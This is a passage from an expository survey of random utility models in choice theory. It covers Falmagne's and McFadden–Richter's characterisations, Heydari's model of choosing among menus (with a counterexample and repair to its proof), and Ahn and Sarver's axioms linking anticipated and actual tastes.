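where the sum runs over all menus E that contain A, including A itself, and |E| is the number of options in E. In the example, K(steak, {steak, chicken}) = .5 − .4 − .4 + .2 = −.1.

In a random utility model, K(a, A) is the probability that a is the best option in A while everything outside A is better than a. To see why, take any ordering in which a is best in A, and let E consist of a and all the options worse than a, so that E contains A. Grouping the orderings by E shows that ρ(a, A) is the sum of K(a, E) over all menus E that contain A, and solving these equations for K gives the alternating sum. Since K(a, A) is a probability, it can't be negative.

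Falmagne (1978) proved the converse. A random choice rule that covers every menu comes from some μ if and only if K(a, A) ≥ 0 for every menu A and every a in A.

*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) describes a way to picture the theorem, due to Fiorini (2004). We can build X from the empty set by adding options one at a time from worst to best, so each ordering is a path through the subsets of X. Suppose one unit of water flows from the empty set to X, and let K(a, A) be the amount that arrives at A when a is the option added. For any random choice rule, the flow into each intermediate set equals the flow out, because the probabilities in every menu add up to 1. If no K(a, A) is negative, we can split the flow into paths, and the amount of water that follows each path is the probability of that ordering under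 μ.

### The axiom of revealed stochastic preference

Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities for every menu. *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* (Border, 2007) discusses an example where the observer sees choices only from pairs. A diner orders steak from {steak, chicken}, chicken from {chicken, fish} and fish from {steak, fish}, each with probability α. No menu contains another, so these data cannot violate regularity.

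If α is 1/2, a μ that gives each of the six orderings probability 1/6 produces the data. If α is 3/4, no μ does. Any ordering that ranks fish above steak must also rank fish above chicken or chicken above steak, so the probability that fish beats steak can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of the other two events. But fish beats steak with probability 3/4, and the other two probabilities are 1/4 each, so they sum to only 1/2.

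McFadden and Richter's axiom of revealed stochastic preference extends this to any collection of menus. Write down any finite list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option on it, with repetitions allowed. The axiom requires that

the sum of the choice probabilities on the list ≤ the largest number of choices on the list that any one ordering makes.

The axiom is necessary because the sum on the left is the expected number of listed choices that agree with a randomly drawn ordering, and an average can't exceed the maximum. For Border's three choices the sum is 3α, and no ordering agrees with more than two of them, so α ≤ 2/3. The three opposite choices give 3(1 − α) ≤ 2, or α ≥ 1/3. Random preferences can produce every α from 1/3 to 2/3. For example, Border gives probability α − 1/3 to each of steak > chicken > fish, chicken > fish > steak and fish > steak > chicken, and 2/3 − α to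 each of the other three orderings.

Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves in one paragraph that the axiom is also sufficient. Each ordering's choices can be recorded as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each option on each observed menu, and the choice probabilities form a list of the same length. They come from some μ exactly when their list is a weighted average of the orderings' lists, that is, when it lies in the polytope with those lists as its corners. If it lies outside, we can choose weights for the entries so that the weighted sum is greater for the data than for any ordering. We can make these weights positive by adding the same constant to all of them, which changes every weighted sum equally because the probabilities in each menu add up to 1. We can then round the weights to fractions and multiply by a common denominator to get whole numbers. Writing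 down each menu-option pair as many times as its whole number gives a list that violates the axiom.

Saito explains why there are two characterisations of the same model. Falmagne worked in mathematical psychology, and Barberà and Pattanaik rediscovered his theorem in economics in 1986 without knowing about his proof. McFadden and Richter obtained their own result in the 1970s but published it only in 1990. *Revealed stochastic preference* (McFadden, 2005) brought the two characterisations together.

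Passing these tests doesn't show that each person has an ordering. Suppose that half of a population picks steak over chicken, chicken over fish and fish over steak, and that the other half makes the three opposite choices. Nobody's choices are transitive, but the data pass the tests because they are the same as when α = 1/2.

### Deterministic choice as a special case

If μ puts all its weight on one ordering, every choice probability is 0 or 1, and the person always picks their favourite available option. This is the standard model of choice with a strict preference.

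Conversely, suppose that every choice probability is 0 or 1 and that the data come from some μ. Every ordering with positive probability must then rank the chosen option first in each observed menu. If the data include all pairs, these choices determine the ordering, so μ assigns that ordering probability 1. If some pairs are missing, several orderings may fit the data, and μ can divide the probability among them.

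When every choice probability is 0 or 1, regularity means that an option picked from a menu is also picked from every smaller menu that contains it. Border shows that the axiom of revealed stochastic preference then implies the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids cycles. For example, α = 1 in Border's data describes someone who picks steak over chicken, chicken over fish and fish over steak. The three probabilities add up to 3, but the axiom limits their sum to 2 because a single ordering can produce at most two of these choices.

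### Testing the model on real data

With n alternatives there are n! orderings and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ Block–Marschak inequalities. For ten alternatives, that is 3,628,800 orderings but only 5,120 inequalities. The number of inequalities still grows quickly, and Chang and colleagues note that the testing problem is NP-hard. Real data also rarely cover all menus. When some menus are missing, the data fit the model if and only if the missing choice probabilities can be filled in so that every inequality holds.

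Chang and colleagues used this idea to test a pilot data set on choice overload, with 24 options and a default. The data cover 301 menus: the default with each single option, the default with each pair, and the full menu. Their method took 25 minutes, compared with 57 hours for the previous one. The test did not reject the model at the 5 per cent level (p = .139). When they kept only 12 randomly chosen options and the default, the median p-value was about .42, which suggests that small experiments may miss violations. They also tested the choices of two AI language models, and both failed the test. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) found that spending by British households contradicts the model but is consistent with one that allows intransitive preferences.

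### Different distributions behind the same choices

With three alternatives, the choice probabilities determine μ. With four they may not. Write abcd for the ordering with a best and d worst, and compare two populations:

- Half have the ordering abcd and half have badc.
- Half have the ordering abdc and half have bacd.

In both populations everyone prefers a and b to c and d. Half prefer a to b, and half prefer c to d. From any menu with both a and b, half choose a and half choose b. If only one of a and b is available, everyone chooses it. From {c, d}, half choose each. So the two populations have the same choice probabilities in every menu, although they have no ordering in common.

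In the flow network, the path for abcd adds d, c, b and a in turn, while the path for badc adds c, d, a and b. The two paths meet at {c, d}. Swapping their steps after that point gives bacd and abdc and leaves the flow along every part of the network unchanged. With three alternatives, no such swap produces new rankings.

The observer can still learn a lot about μ. All distributions that produce the same choice probabilities have the same K(a, A), and therefore the same probability that any given set of options ranks below a. They can differ in how tastes are correlated. In the first population, the people who prefer a to b are the ones who prefer c to d, and in the second they are the ones who prefer d to c. An observer who saw the same people choose from both {a, b} and {c, d} could tell the populations apart. Lin suggests collecting such joint data to restore uniqueness.

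Another solution is to restrict μ. In Elchin Suleymanov's version, which Im lists, how people rank their top options is independent of how they rank the rest. In the example, each of the four orderings then has probability 1/4. For choices among lotteries, μ is unique if every possible preference obeys expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) shows that μ is also unique in a model of disappointment-averse people, but not in some other models close to expected utility.

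### When the observer cannot match choices to menus

Sales records may not show which menu each choice came from. Azrieli and Rehbeck cite an estimate that about 8 per cent of grocery products are out of stock at any time, and a scanner may list an item that is still in the storeroom. Suppose, then, that the observer has only overall totals. Let m(A) be the share of customers who faced menu A, and λ(a) the share of all customers who chose a. The model then requires only that

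λ(a) = Σ m(A) ρ(a, A),

where the sum runs over all menus A that contain a, and ρ comes from some μ.

Some combinations of m and λ are impossible under any theory. If 30 per cent of diners faced a menu with nothing but steak, at least 30 per cent must have ordered steak. In general, for each set of options, the share of choices that fall in the set must be at least the share of people whose menus contained only options from that set. Azrieli and Rehbeck show that if all these inequalities hold, some μ explains the data, so the random utility model places no further restrictions on m and λ.

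The proof uses a 1971 theorem by Lloyd Shapley about cooperative games. If the menu shares m are fixed and everyone has the same ordering, that ordering determines a list of sales shares λ. Shapley's theorem implies that the lists satisfying the inequalities form a polytope whose corners are exactly the lists that come from single orderings. Every other point in the polytope is a weighted average of corners, and the weights give a distribution μ over orderings.

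Border's failing data show how much information is lost when we see only each dish's total orders. If α = 3/4 and a third of diners face each pair of dishes, each dish gets a third of all orders. Equal weights on all six orderings explain these totals perfectly, but no μ can explain the choices from all three pairs.

Even so, the totals limit how popular an option can be. Suppose that 10 per cent of diners can get only steak, 30 per cent can't get it at all, and the other 60 per cent can get steak or something else. If steak makes up 40 per cent of all orders, 30 of those 40 percentage points come from diners who had a choice. Everyone whose favourite dish is steak orders it when they can, so at most .3/.6, or half, of all diners have steak as their favourite.

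Restricting tastes makes the model testable again. If every pair is on offer to some people, ruling out even one preference ordering makes some otherwise possible totals impossible. For example, if everyone prefers any fresh dish to any frozen one, people order frozen dishes only when there are no fresh ones, so the share of frozen dishes in all orders must equal the share of menus that have only frozen dishes. By contrast, Luce's rule, under which choice probabilities are proportional to fixed weights, fits almost any totals, though the observer can often recover the weights.

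These results assume that people's tastes are unrelated to the menus they face. That is reasonable when menus vary because a delivery fails to arrive, but not when people choose their own restaurants. Azrieli and Rehbeck illustrate the second case with Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, in which a tempting option can make a menu worse even for someone who resists it. Suppose the available menus are {a}, {c}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Someone who wanted a could have avoided temptation by picking {a}, and likewise for c, so everyone who picks {a, b} or {b, c} chooses b. Nobody picks {a, b, c}, since each option on it is also on a smaller menu. The shares of people who pick each menu therefore completely determine the share who choose each option.

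## Random choice among menus

Random preferences can also explain how people choose between restaurants. If 80 per cent of diners go to one restaurant and 20 per cent to another, it may be because they have different favourite dishes and each goes to the restaurant that serves their favourite. Heydari (2019), in *Stochastic choice over menus*, worked out which choice probabilities such a population can produce.

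In Heydari's model, a person's strict ordering of the dishes is drawn at random from a fixed distribution μ. The person ranks menus by their best dish, as in the standard model, and chooses one of the highest-ranked menus available. They already know which dish they want when they choose a menu.

Suppose there are three dishes, and the ordering abc (a best, c worst) has probability .5, bca has .3 and cab has .2. If the available menus are {a, b} and {c}, everyone with abc or bca chooses {a, b}, so {a, b} is chosen with probability .8.

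### Why overlapping menus tie

Suppose the menus are {a, b} and {b, c}. People with abc choose {a, b} and people with cab choose {b, c}. People with bca want b, which both restaurants serve, so they are indifferent between the restaurants even though they are never indifferent between dishes. The model doesn't determine where they go, so the probability of {a, b} can be anywhere from .5, if they all choose {b, c}, to .8, if they all choose {a, b}.

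The same reasoning works for any collection of menus. Let A be one of them, and let R be the set of all dishes that the rival menus offer between them. The best dish available is either one that only A offers (a member of A − R), one that A shares with a rival (A ∩ R), or one that only rivals offer (R − A). A person must choose A in the first case, may choose it in the second, and can't in the third. So

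P(the best dish is in A − R) ≤ ρ(A) ≤ P(the best dish is in A),

where ρ(A) is the probability of choosing A from the collection. Heydari uses these bounds as the formal statement of the model.

Strict preferences rule out ties between dishes but not between menus. Heydari omitted a tie-breaking rule because it would complicate the model without adding much. If an observer instead recorded the whole set of best menus, as in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, exact predictions would replace the bounds. In the example, 50 per cent of people would name {a, b} alone, 20 per cent would name {b, c} alone, and 30 per cent would name both.

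The model doesn't specify how people break ties, so regularity can fail for menus. Suppose everyone with bca goes to {b, c}, so that {a, b} gets .5. Then a third restaurant opens that serves only b. The people with bca now have three equally good restaurants, and if they all pick {a, b}, the probability of {a, b} rises to .8. An observer who treated restaurants as ordinary options would conclude that random preferences can't explain the data.

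### The four axioms

The data are the probabilities of choosing each menu from each collection of menus. Heydari proves that these probabilities satisfy the bounds for some μ if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

**Revealed stochastic preference on singletons.** When every menu has one dish, choosing a menu amounts to choosing a dish, so the axiom of revealed stochastic preference must hold for these menus. In the example, {a} is chosen over {b} with probability .7, {b} over {c} with probability .8 and {c} over {a} with probability .5. These probabilities add up to 2, the most the axiom allows for a cycle of three menus.

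Under **merging additivity**, if two of three menus with no dishes in common merge, the probability of choosing the merged menu is the sum of their old probabilities. In the example, people choose {a}, {b} and {c} with probabilities .5, .3 and .2, so they choose {a, b} over {c} with probability .5 + .3 = .8.

**Reorganisation invariance.** If menu A shares no dish with its rivals, the probability of choosing it depends only on which dishes the rivals offer between them, not on which rival offers which dish. For example, if people choose {a} with probability .5 when the rivals are {b} and {c}, they also do so when the only rival is {b, c}, or when the rivals are {b} and {b, c}.

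**Disjointing inequalities.** These are for menus that overlap:

- (a) If A drops every dish that a rival also offers, its probability can't rise.
- (b) The fall in its probability is at most the probability that people would choose the shared dishes alone over the rivals, after the rivals have dropped those dishes.

In a choice between {a, b} and {b, c}, dropping b from the first menu leaves {a}, which people choose over {b, c} with probability .5, so by (a) they choose {a, b} with probability at least .5. Dropping b from the second menu leaves only c, which b beats with probability .8, so the upper limit from (b) is .5 + .8 = 1.3. This has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The correct limit of .8 comes from applying (a) to {b, c}. People choose {c} over {a, b} with probability .2, so they choose {b, c} with probability at least .2 and {a, b} with probability at most .8.

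Under merging additivity and reorganisation invariance, an observer can treat a whole restaurant as a single option, as long as no two restaurants share a dish. Economists often group products in sales data in a similar way, for example by treating every breakfast other than the leading cereals as one "outside option". Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2025), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, show that such grouping can go wrong when the contents of the group vary and the analyst can't see them. For example, a premium cereal may be sold mainly in rich areas, where the other breakfasts are better too, so the outside option can become more popular when the premium cereal is available. The grouped data fit a random utility model if the contents don't vary with the other options, or if everyone ranks the members of each group next to one another. The first condition holds for restaurants with fixed,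 known menus, but not for a restaurant that changes its dishes whenever a competitor opens.

### From the axioms to the bounds

It is easy to check that the bounds imply the axioms. The proof of the converse has three steps.

1. By McFadden and Richter's theorem, the axiom on singletons guarantees that some μ explains all choices among one-dish menus.

2. Suppose A has no dish in common with its rivals. Reorganisation invariance lets us combine the rivals into one menu R. Merging additivity then lets us split one dish off from A, so that ρ(A) is the probability of that dish plus the probability of the rest of A. We can now combine the dish with R and repeat the step until A has been split completely. Each dish ends up with the probability that it would have if every dish were on its own menu, which by step 1 is the probability that it is the best one available. So ρ(A) is the probability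 that the best dish is in A.

3. Suppose A shares dishes with its rivals. The menu A − R does not overlap with them, so step 2 gives its probability, and inequality (a) turns this into the lower bound for A. For the upper bound, Heydari uses inequality (b) and a lemma, according to which

P(the best dish is in A − R) + P(the best dish in A ∩ R beats everything in R − A) = P(the best dish is in A).

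Choices among menus reveal no more about μ than choices among dishes do, because every bound depends only on how likely each dish is to be the best in a given set.

### A gap in the proof

The lemma in step 3 is false for overlapping menus, because the two events on the left can both occur. For the menus {a, b} and {b, c}, a person with the ordering abc likes a best and also prefers b to c, so the formula counts that person twice. The left side is .5 + .8 = 1.3, but the probability that the best dish is in {a, b} is .8. Heydari states the lemma for menus with no dishes in common, where it is trivially true, and then applies it to menus that overlap.

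The error matters when there are three or more menus. The counterexample and repair below are not in Heydari's paper, but a reader can verify them by hand.

Let half of the population have the ordering aeb and half bae. There are three restaurants, {a, e}, {b, e} and {b}. Everyone whose favourite is a must go to {a, e}, and everyone whose favourite is b must go to one of the others, so the model requires that {a, e} be chosen with probability .5. Suppose people instead choose the three restaurants with probabilities .8, .1 and .1, and that choices from all other collections follow the model.

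The first three axioms place no restriction on this collection, because each of its menus shares a dish with another. In the table, disjointing inequality (a) requires the second column to be at least as large as the third, and inequality (b) requires the fourth to be no larger than the fifth.

| Menu | Probability | After dropping shared dishes | Fall | Largest fall that (b) allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
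| {a, e} | .8 | {a}: .5 | .3 | {e} against {b}: .5 |
| {b, e} | .1 | nothing left: 0 | .1 | {b, e} against {a}: .5 |
| {b} | .1 | nothing left: 0 | .1 | {b} against {a, e} and {e}: .5 |

The data pass every test but contradict the model. Inequality (b) is too loose for {a, e} because it compares the shared dish e only with b. Half the population prefers e to b, but nobody likes e best, because everyone prefers a to e.

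The repair is to compare the shared dishes with all the other dishes together, including those that only A offers:

ρ(A) − ρ(A − R) ≤ the probability of choosing A ∩ R over a single menu with all the other dishes.

By step 2, the right side is the probability that the best dish is in A ∩ R. Adding the probability that it is in A − R gives the probability that it is in A, which is the upper bound required in step 3. In the counterexample, people never choose {e} over {a, b}, so the probability of {a, e} can't exceed .5. In the earlier example, people choose {b} over {a, c} with probability .3, so the correct upper bound for {a, b} is .5 + .3 = .8.

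The theorem can be saved without changing the axiom. Heydari states the disjointing inequalities for "every menu m and set of menus M", which allows M to include m itself. If it does, all of m's dishes count as shared, and (b) caps the probability of choosing m at what it would be if all of m's dishes were removed from the rival menus. For {a, e} this is the probability of being chosen over {b}, which is .5, as it should be. But Heydari's explanation and proof take M to be the other restaurants, and on that reading the axioms are too weak.

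### Sharing out the ties

With four or more menus, even the bounds are too weak. Suppose the restaurants are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, and that half of the population likes a best and half likes b best. Each restaurant can then have any probability from 0 to .5. Probabilities of .5, .5, 0 and 0 satisfy all the bounds, but then everyone whose favourite is b would go to a restaurant that doesn't serve it.

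The problem is that the bounds treat each menu separately. This is harmless with three menus, because the combined share of any two is 1 minus the share of the third. With four, we also have to look at pairs. In general, for any group of restaurants,

the group's combined share ≤ the share of people whose favourite available dish is on at least one of the group's menus.

Here {a, c} and {a, d} have a combined share of 1, but only half of the population has a favourite on either menu.

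These inequalities are also sufficient. Azrieli and Rehbeck use an equivalent set to decide whether sales totals are compatible with the menus that customers faced. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, states the general theorem, which Gale proved in 1957 for transport problems. Suppliers ship goods to buyers, and each supplier can reach only certain buyers. If total supply equals total demand, a shipping plan exists exactly when no group of buyers demands more than the combined supply of the suppliers who can reach at least one of them. In our case, the suppliers are groups of people with the same favourite dish, and the buyers are restaurants. If we apply the theorem to every collection of menus, the axiom on singletons and these inequalities together characterise the population that Heydari describes.

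### Tastes settled before or after the menu choice

Kreps's diner chooses a restaurant first and learns their taste later. To compare the two models, we give this diner the same three orderings with the same probabilities, and value a favourite dish at 1, a second choice at .5 and a third choice at 0. The expected value is then .6 for {a}, .55 for {b}, .35 for {c}, .75 for {b, c}, .9 for {a, b} and 1 for the full menu.

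| Choice | Probability if tastes are settled before | Probability if tastes are settled after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a} from {a}, {b} and {c} | .5 | 1 |
| {b, c} over {a} | .5 | 1 |
| {a, b} over {c} | .8 | 1 |
| {a, b} over {b, c} | .5 to .8 | 1 |
| {a, b, c} over {a, b} | .2 to 1 | 1 |

Kreps's diner violates merging additivity. They never choose {b} or {c} when {a} is available, but they always choose {b, c} over {a}, because a restaurant with two dishes is more likely to have something they will want. In Heydari's model, nobody strictly prefers {b, c} to both {b} and {c}. A larger menu attracts more people only because it contains more people's favourites.

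The timing also determines which choice looks random. If tastes are settled before the choice of restaurant, people go to different restaurants, and each orders the dish they came for. If tastes are settled afterward, the diner always goes to the same restaurant but orders different dishes. Heydari points out that choices among menus are also deterministic in John Stovall's 2010 model, because a person learns which temptation they face only after choosing a menu.

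If people know their tastes when they choose a restaurant, its customers are not a random sample of the population. When the menus are {a, b} and {c}, people with the ordering abc or bca choose {a, b}, and .5/.8 = 62.5 per cent of them order a. In the whole population, 70 per cent prefer a to b. The figure is higher because it includes people with the ordering cab, who prefer a to b but go to the other restaurant for c.

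Wang gives a more extreme example. Half of the users of a delivery app prefer a sushi place to a pizzeria, and half have the opposite preference. A third restaurant, which nobody orders from, appears mainly in the feeds of sushi lovers. The sushi place gets 90 per cent of orders when the third restaurant is in the feed and 10 per cent when it isn't, so the third restaurant looks like a very effective decoy. Wang proves that if menus can depend on people's tastes in any way, rational people can generate any choice frequencies, so regularity and the Block–Marschak inequalities no longer have to hold.

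The data can still be informative if the observer knows how often each menu appears. In the example, each feed appears half the time, and Wang's method shows that exactly half of users prefer the sushi place to the pizzeria. If everyone saw all three restaurants, between 45 and 50 per cent would order from the sushi place, so there is no decoy effect.

Heydari's model is easier to test with such data because it restricts which restaurant each person chooses. Everyone gets their favourite of all the dishes at the available restaurants, so a dish's share of all orders, summed over restaurants, must equal its random utility probability in the union of the menus. When {a, b} competes with {c}, for example, the shares of a, b and c must be .5, .3 and .2, however ties are broken.

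### Populations of Kreps's diners

Heydari suggests extending the analysis to people with Kreps's preference for flexibility. Such people would differ in what they expect to want, so their choices of menus would look random too.

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, analyse a closely related model. In the version with two periods, and with nothing to consume in the first, a person values a menu A at

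U₀(A) = δ E[max U₁(p) | what the person knows now],

where the maximum runs over the options p in A, and δ discounts the future. The information, the discount factor and the later utility U₁ can all vary, so the observer sees random choices both among menus and from them. Frick and colleagues characterise the model with conditions that include stochastic versions of preference for flexibility and of correct anticipation of later choices. Their data are richer than Heydari's. The options are lotteries, and the observer knows how often people choose each option from a menu given their earlier choices.

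They also warn against an easier and common way to make menu choices random in applied work, which is to add a separate random shock to the value of each action, including the choice of a menu. Suppose a person can take option a now, or wait without penalty and choose between a and b later. Someone with Kreps's preferences is never worse off waiting. With shocks to actions, the person may decide early more than half the time, even when waiting would bring useful information.

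For Heydari's own kind of data, with finitely many dishes and no lotteries, there is a simple answer if people are never indifferent between different menus. The argument is again not from Heydari's paper, but it follows from Kreps's conditions. When no two menus tie, ordinal submodularity holds automatically, and preference for flexibility means that every menu is strictly better than each of its proper subsets. With three dishes, 48 rankings of the seven menus have this property. Stoye's proof of the revealed preference theorem works for any finite set of deterministic choice rules, so it covers these rankings too. Choices among menus can therefore come from such a population if and only if they satisfy two conditions:

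- The axiom of revealed stochastic preference holds when we treat each menu as a single option.
- If one menu contains another and has at least one more dish, people always choose the larger of the two.

These conditions don't include merging additivity, so the diner in the right-hand column of the table satisfies them. They do imply regularity for menus, so {a, b} can't become more popular after a restaurant that serves only b opens.

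The assumption about ties matters as much here as it does for dishes. Someone who is indifferent among all menus satisfies both of Kreps's conditions. If we allow such people and don't restrict how they choose, a population of Kreps's diners can produce any choice probabilities.

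## Checking anticipated tastes against actual choices

Ahn and Sarver combine a model of choice among menus with a model of choice from menus, so that they can check the tastes a diner expects against the tastes the diner turns out to have. The menus in both models contain lotteries.

### Menus of lotteries

A lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. For example, a dish might have a 50 per cent chance of being chicken and a 50 per cent chance of being fish. An ordinary dish is a lottery with one certain outcome. Each possible taste must obey expected utility, so the value of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

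Dekel and colleagues use lotteries to tell apart the two sets of tastes that fit a diner who ranks menus by length. In states 1 to 3, one dish is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1 each. In states 4 to 6, the three dishes are worth 2, 1 and 0 in various orders. Now offer this diner two menus:

- steak, or a coin flip between chicken and fish;
- the same two options, or a coin flip between steak and chicken.

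With states 1 to 3, the extra coin flip is never strictly the best option, and both menus are worth 5. With states 4 to 6, chicken is worth 2, steak 1 and fish 0 in one state. The extra coin flip is worth 1.5 there and the other two options are worth 1 each, so the longer menu is worth 5 and the shorter one 4.5. The observer can tell from the diner's choice between the two menus which set of tastes is wrong.

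Dekel and colleagues concede that menus of lotteries over dishes are artificial, but argue that a diner cares about spices, temperature and texture, so every dish is already a lottery over these qualities.

In the version that Ahn and Sarver use, the value of a menu A is still Kreps's sum with explicit beliefs, but the options are lotteries:

V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) max Uₛ(p),

where the maximum runs over the lotteries p in A. There are finitely many states, each has positive probability μ(s), and no two states have the same preference over lotteries. In the *Supplement to "Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice"* (2013), Ahn and Sarver show that a ranking of finite menus has this form if and only if it satisfies six axioms:

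- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous, so sufficiently small changes to two menus do not reverse a strict preference between them.
- A menu is at least as good as each of its subsets.
- Some menu is strictly better than some other menu.
- For some number K, every menu has a subset of at most K options that is as good as the whole menu.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then mixing both menus with any menu C in the same proportions leaves the first mixture strictly better.

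A half-and-half mixture of menus A and C contains every lottery that flips a coin between an option from A and an option from C. Dekel and colleagues justify independence in two steps. First, if a coin decides whether the diner will choose from A or from C, replacing A with B matters only if the coin selects that menu, so the diner should prefer the gamble with A exactly when they prefer A to B. Second, ordering from the mixed menu means naming one option for each side of the coin. A diner who obeys expected utility names their favourite in A and their favourite in C, which they would also have picked after the coin landed. The mixed menu is therefore as good as the coin flip between menus, provided that the diner doesn't mind whether the coin lands before or after they order.

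Kreps's condition 1.5 is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. Suppose A ~ A ∪ B. Independence and continuity together preserve ties, so ½A + ½(A ∪ C) ~ ½(A ∪ B) + ½(A ∪ C). The second mixture contains everything in ½A + ½(A ∪ B ∪ C). For example, it contains a coin flip between an option from A and one from B, because the B option is in A ∪ B and the A option is in A ∪ C. So ½A + ½(A ∪ C) is at least as good as ½A + ½(A ∪ B ∪ C). By independence, A ∪ B ∪ C can't be strictly better than A ∪ C.

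In 2007, Dekel, Sarver and colleagues fixed a gap in the original 2001 axioms for additive values. If some states can count against a menu, the ranking of menus must satisfy a stronger continuity condition. The condition isn't needed for people who never prefer a smaller menu.

The ranking now determines the tastes, as a construction by Ahn and Sarver shows. Take any finite list of different tastes and start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability. For each taste, move a small fixed distance from this lottery in the direction in which its utility rises fastest. A move of the same length in any other direction raises that utility by less, so each taste has its own strict favourite on the menu of all these lotteries. Removing one of the lotteries makes the menu worse exactly when the corresponding taste is among the person's states. If two sets of tastes produce the same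 ranking, applying this test to every taste in both sets shows that the sets are the same.

Counting tastes is therefore meaningful. If a second diner gains from an addition to a menu whenever a first diner does, the second diner's tastes include all of the first's.

### Random expected utility

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, modelled the choice from the menu. A utility function over lotteries comes up at random, from a distribution that is the same for every menu, and the person picks the best lottery available. They show that a random choice rule has this form if and only if it satisfies four axioms. One is regularity, which the ordinary random utility model also implies. The other three concern lotteries:

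- **Extremeness:** people never choose a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. Someone who can have steak or chicken doesn't order a coin flip between them, because whichever dish they want is better than the coin flip.
- **Linearity:** if every option on a menu gets the same 50 per cent chance of turning into soup, each option keeps its choice probability.
- **Mixture continuity:** choice probabilities change continuously as the proportions change in a mixture of two menus.

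With finitely many tastes, some menus must contain ties, because a person with a given taste is indifferent between many pairs of lotteries. Gul and Pesendorfer handle these ties with a second random utility function, the tie-breaker, which picks one of the tied lotteries. Their *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) shows that every tie-breaker leads to exactly one random choice rule, which satisfies the four axioms.

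The choice probabilities determine the distribution of tastes, which they need not do when the options are plain dishes. Lin traces the difference to joint choices, because under expected utility an observer can work out how often the same person would make a given choice from one menu and a given choice from another. This separates the two populations that made identical choices from every menu made from a, b, c and d. Half of the first population has the ordering abcd and half has badc, while the second is split evenly between abdc and bacd. When both populations choose from the half-and-half mixture of {a, b} and {c, d}, half of the first choose the coin flip between a and c, and the rest choose the one between b and d. In the second, half choose the coin flip between a and d, and the rest choose the one between b and c.

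This depends on everyone obeying expected utility, and the choices can't confirm that they do. Lin constructs a population in which nobody obeys it, but whose choices among lotteries over three prizes exactly match those of a population in which everyone does.

### Beliefs and utility gaps

Each kind of data still leaves something undetermined. Suppose two diners will each want either steak or chicken. The utility gap in a state is how much more utility a diner gets from the dish they want than from the other, which has utility 0.

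| | First diner | Second diner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of wanting steak | .9 | .5 |
| Probability of wanting chicken | .1 | .5 |
| Gap when they want steak | 1 | 1.8 |
| Gap when they want chicken | 1 | .2 |
| Value of {steak} | .9 | .9 |
| Value of {chicken} | .1 | .1 |
| Value of {steak, chicken} | 1 | 1 |
| Share of steak in orders from {steak, chicken} | .9 | .5 |

Preferences over menus of lotteries don't distinguish these diners. Let h be the highest chance of steak that any option on a menu offers, and k the highest chance of chicken. The menu is worth .9h + .1k to the first diner and .5 × 1.8h + .5 × .2k to the second, which also equals .9h + .1k.

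The orders do distinguish the two diners. Only the first diner's numbers fit if steak makes up 90 per cent of orders from {steak, chicken}, and only the second's fit if it makes up half. For any share f of steak orders strictly between 0 and 1, the gaps must be proportional to .9/f and .1/(1 − f).

Orders alone would not be enough either. Suppose a diner orders steak on nine evenings out of ten but prefers it to chicken by only .1 on those evenings, and prefers chicken by 1 on the others. Then {steak} is worth .09 and {chicken} is worth .1, so the diner would rather lose steak if the restaurant had to drop one of the dishes.

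### Two axioms that link the decisions

Ahn and Sarver start with a first-period ranking of menus that satisfies the six axioms and a second-period random choice rule that comes from finitely many tastes and a tie-breaker. They add two axioms that connect the ranking to the choice rule.

Axiom 1: if A ∪ {p} ≻ A, then the person chooses p from A ∪ {p} with positive probability.

A diner who prefers the restaurant with chicken must therefore sometimes order the chicken. Given regularity and the assumption that larger menus are never worse, Axiom 1 is equivalent to what Ahn and Sarver call consequentialism, the condition that two menus are equally good if the person's choice probabilities are the same for both. Axiom 1 implies consequentialism because we can remove the options that the person never chooses, one at a time. By regularity, the remaining choice probabilities don't change, and by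 Axiom 1, each smaller menu is as good as the one before. Both menus are then as good as the set of options that the person does choose. Someone who resists a tempting cake violates consequentialism, since they order the same salad with or without cake on the menu but have a worse time when it is there.

The converse of Axiom 1 would be too strong. Suppose a kitchen serves the same steak on white plates and on blue plates, and the diner picks a plate at random. The diner often orders the blue-plate steak but would be no worse off without it on the menu. Axiom 2 therefore applies only to choices that persist under small changes.

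Under Axiom 2, the person strictly prefers the menu A ∪ {p} to A if p is not in A and there is some distance ε > 0 such that the person chooses q from B ∪ {q} with positive probability whenever the lottery q is within ε of p and the menu B is within ε of A.

In the plates example, let A contain only the white-plate steak and let p be the blue-plate steak. Change p so that it has a half per cent chance of turning out to be chicken, and add to A a white-plate steak with a 1 per cent chance of turning out to be chicken. The pure white-plate steak is now strictly best on steak evenings, and the one with a 1 per cent chance of chicken is strictly best on chicken evenings, so the diner never orders the altered blue-plate steak. We can make the changes as small as we like, so no ε satisfies the condition, and Axiom 2 doesn't require the blue-plate steak to improve the menu.

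Now let p be chicken. On chicken evenings the diner strictly prefers it to steak, and small changes to the two dishes would not reverse this preference. The condition holds, so {steak, chicken} must be strictly better than {steak}.

### Theorems 1 and 2

The main result, Theorem 1, is that the two axioms hold if and only if one set of states, with one set of utilities and probabilities, explains both the ranking of menus and the choices from them.

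The proof uses the menu on which every taste has its own strict favourite, built this time from all the tastes that the person anticipates and all those that occur. Removing the favourite of an anticipated taste makes the menu worse. By Axiom 1 the person sometimes chooses that favourite, so it is a best option for some taste that occurs. Only the anticipated taste ranks it best on this menu, so that taste occurs. Conversely, when a taste occurs, the person chooses its favourite, even after small changes to the menu. By Axiom 2 removing that favourite makes the menu worse, so the taste is anticipated. The two sets of tastes are therefore identical.

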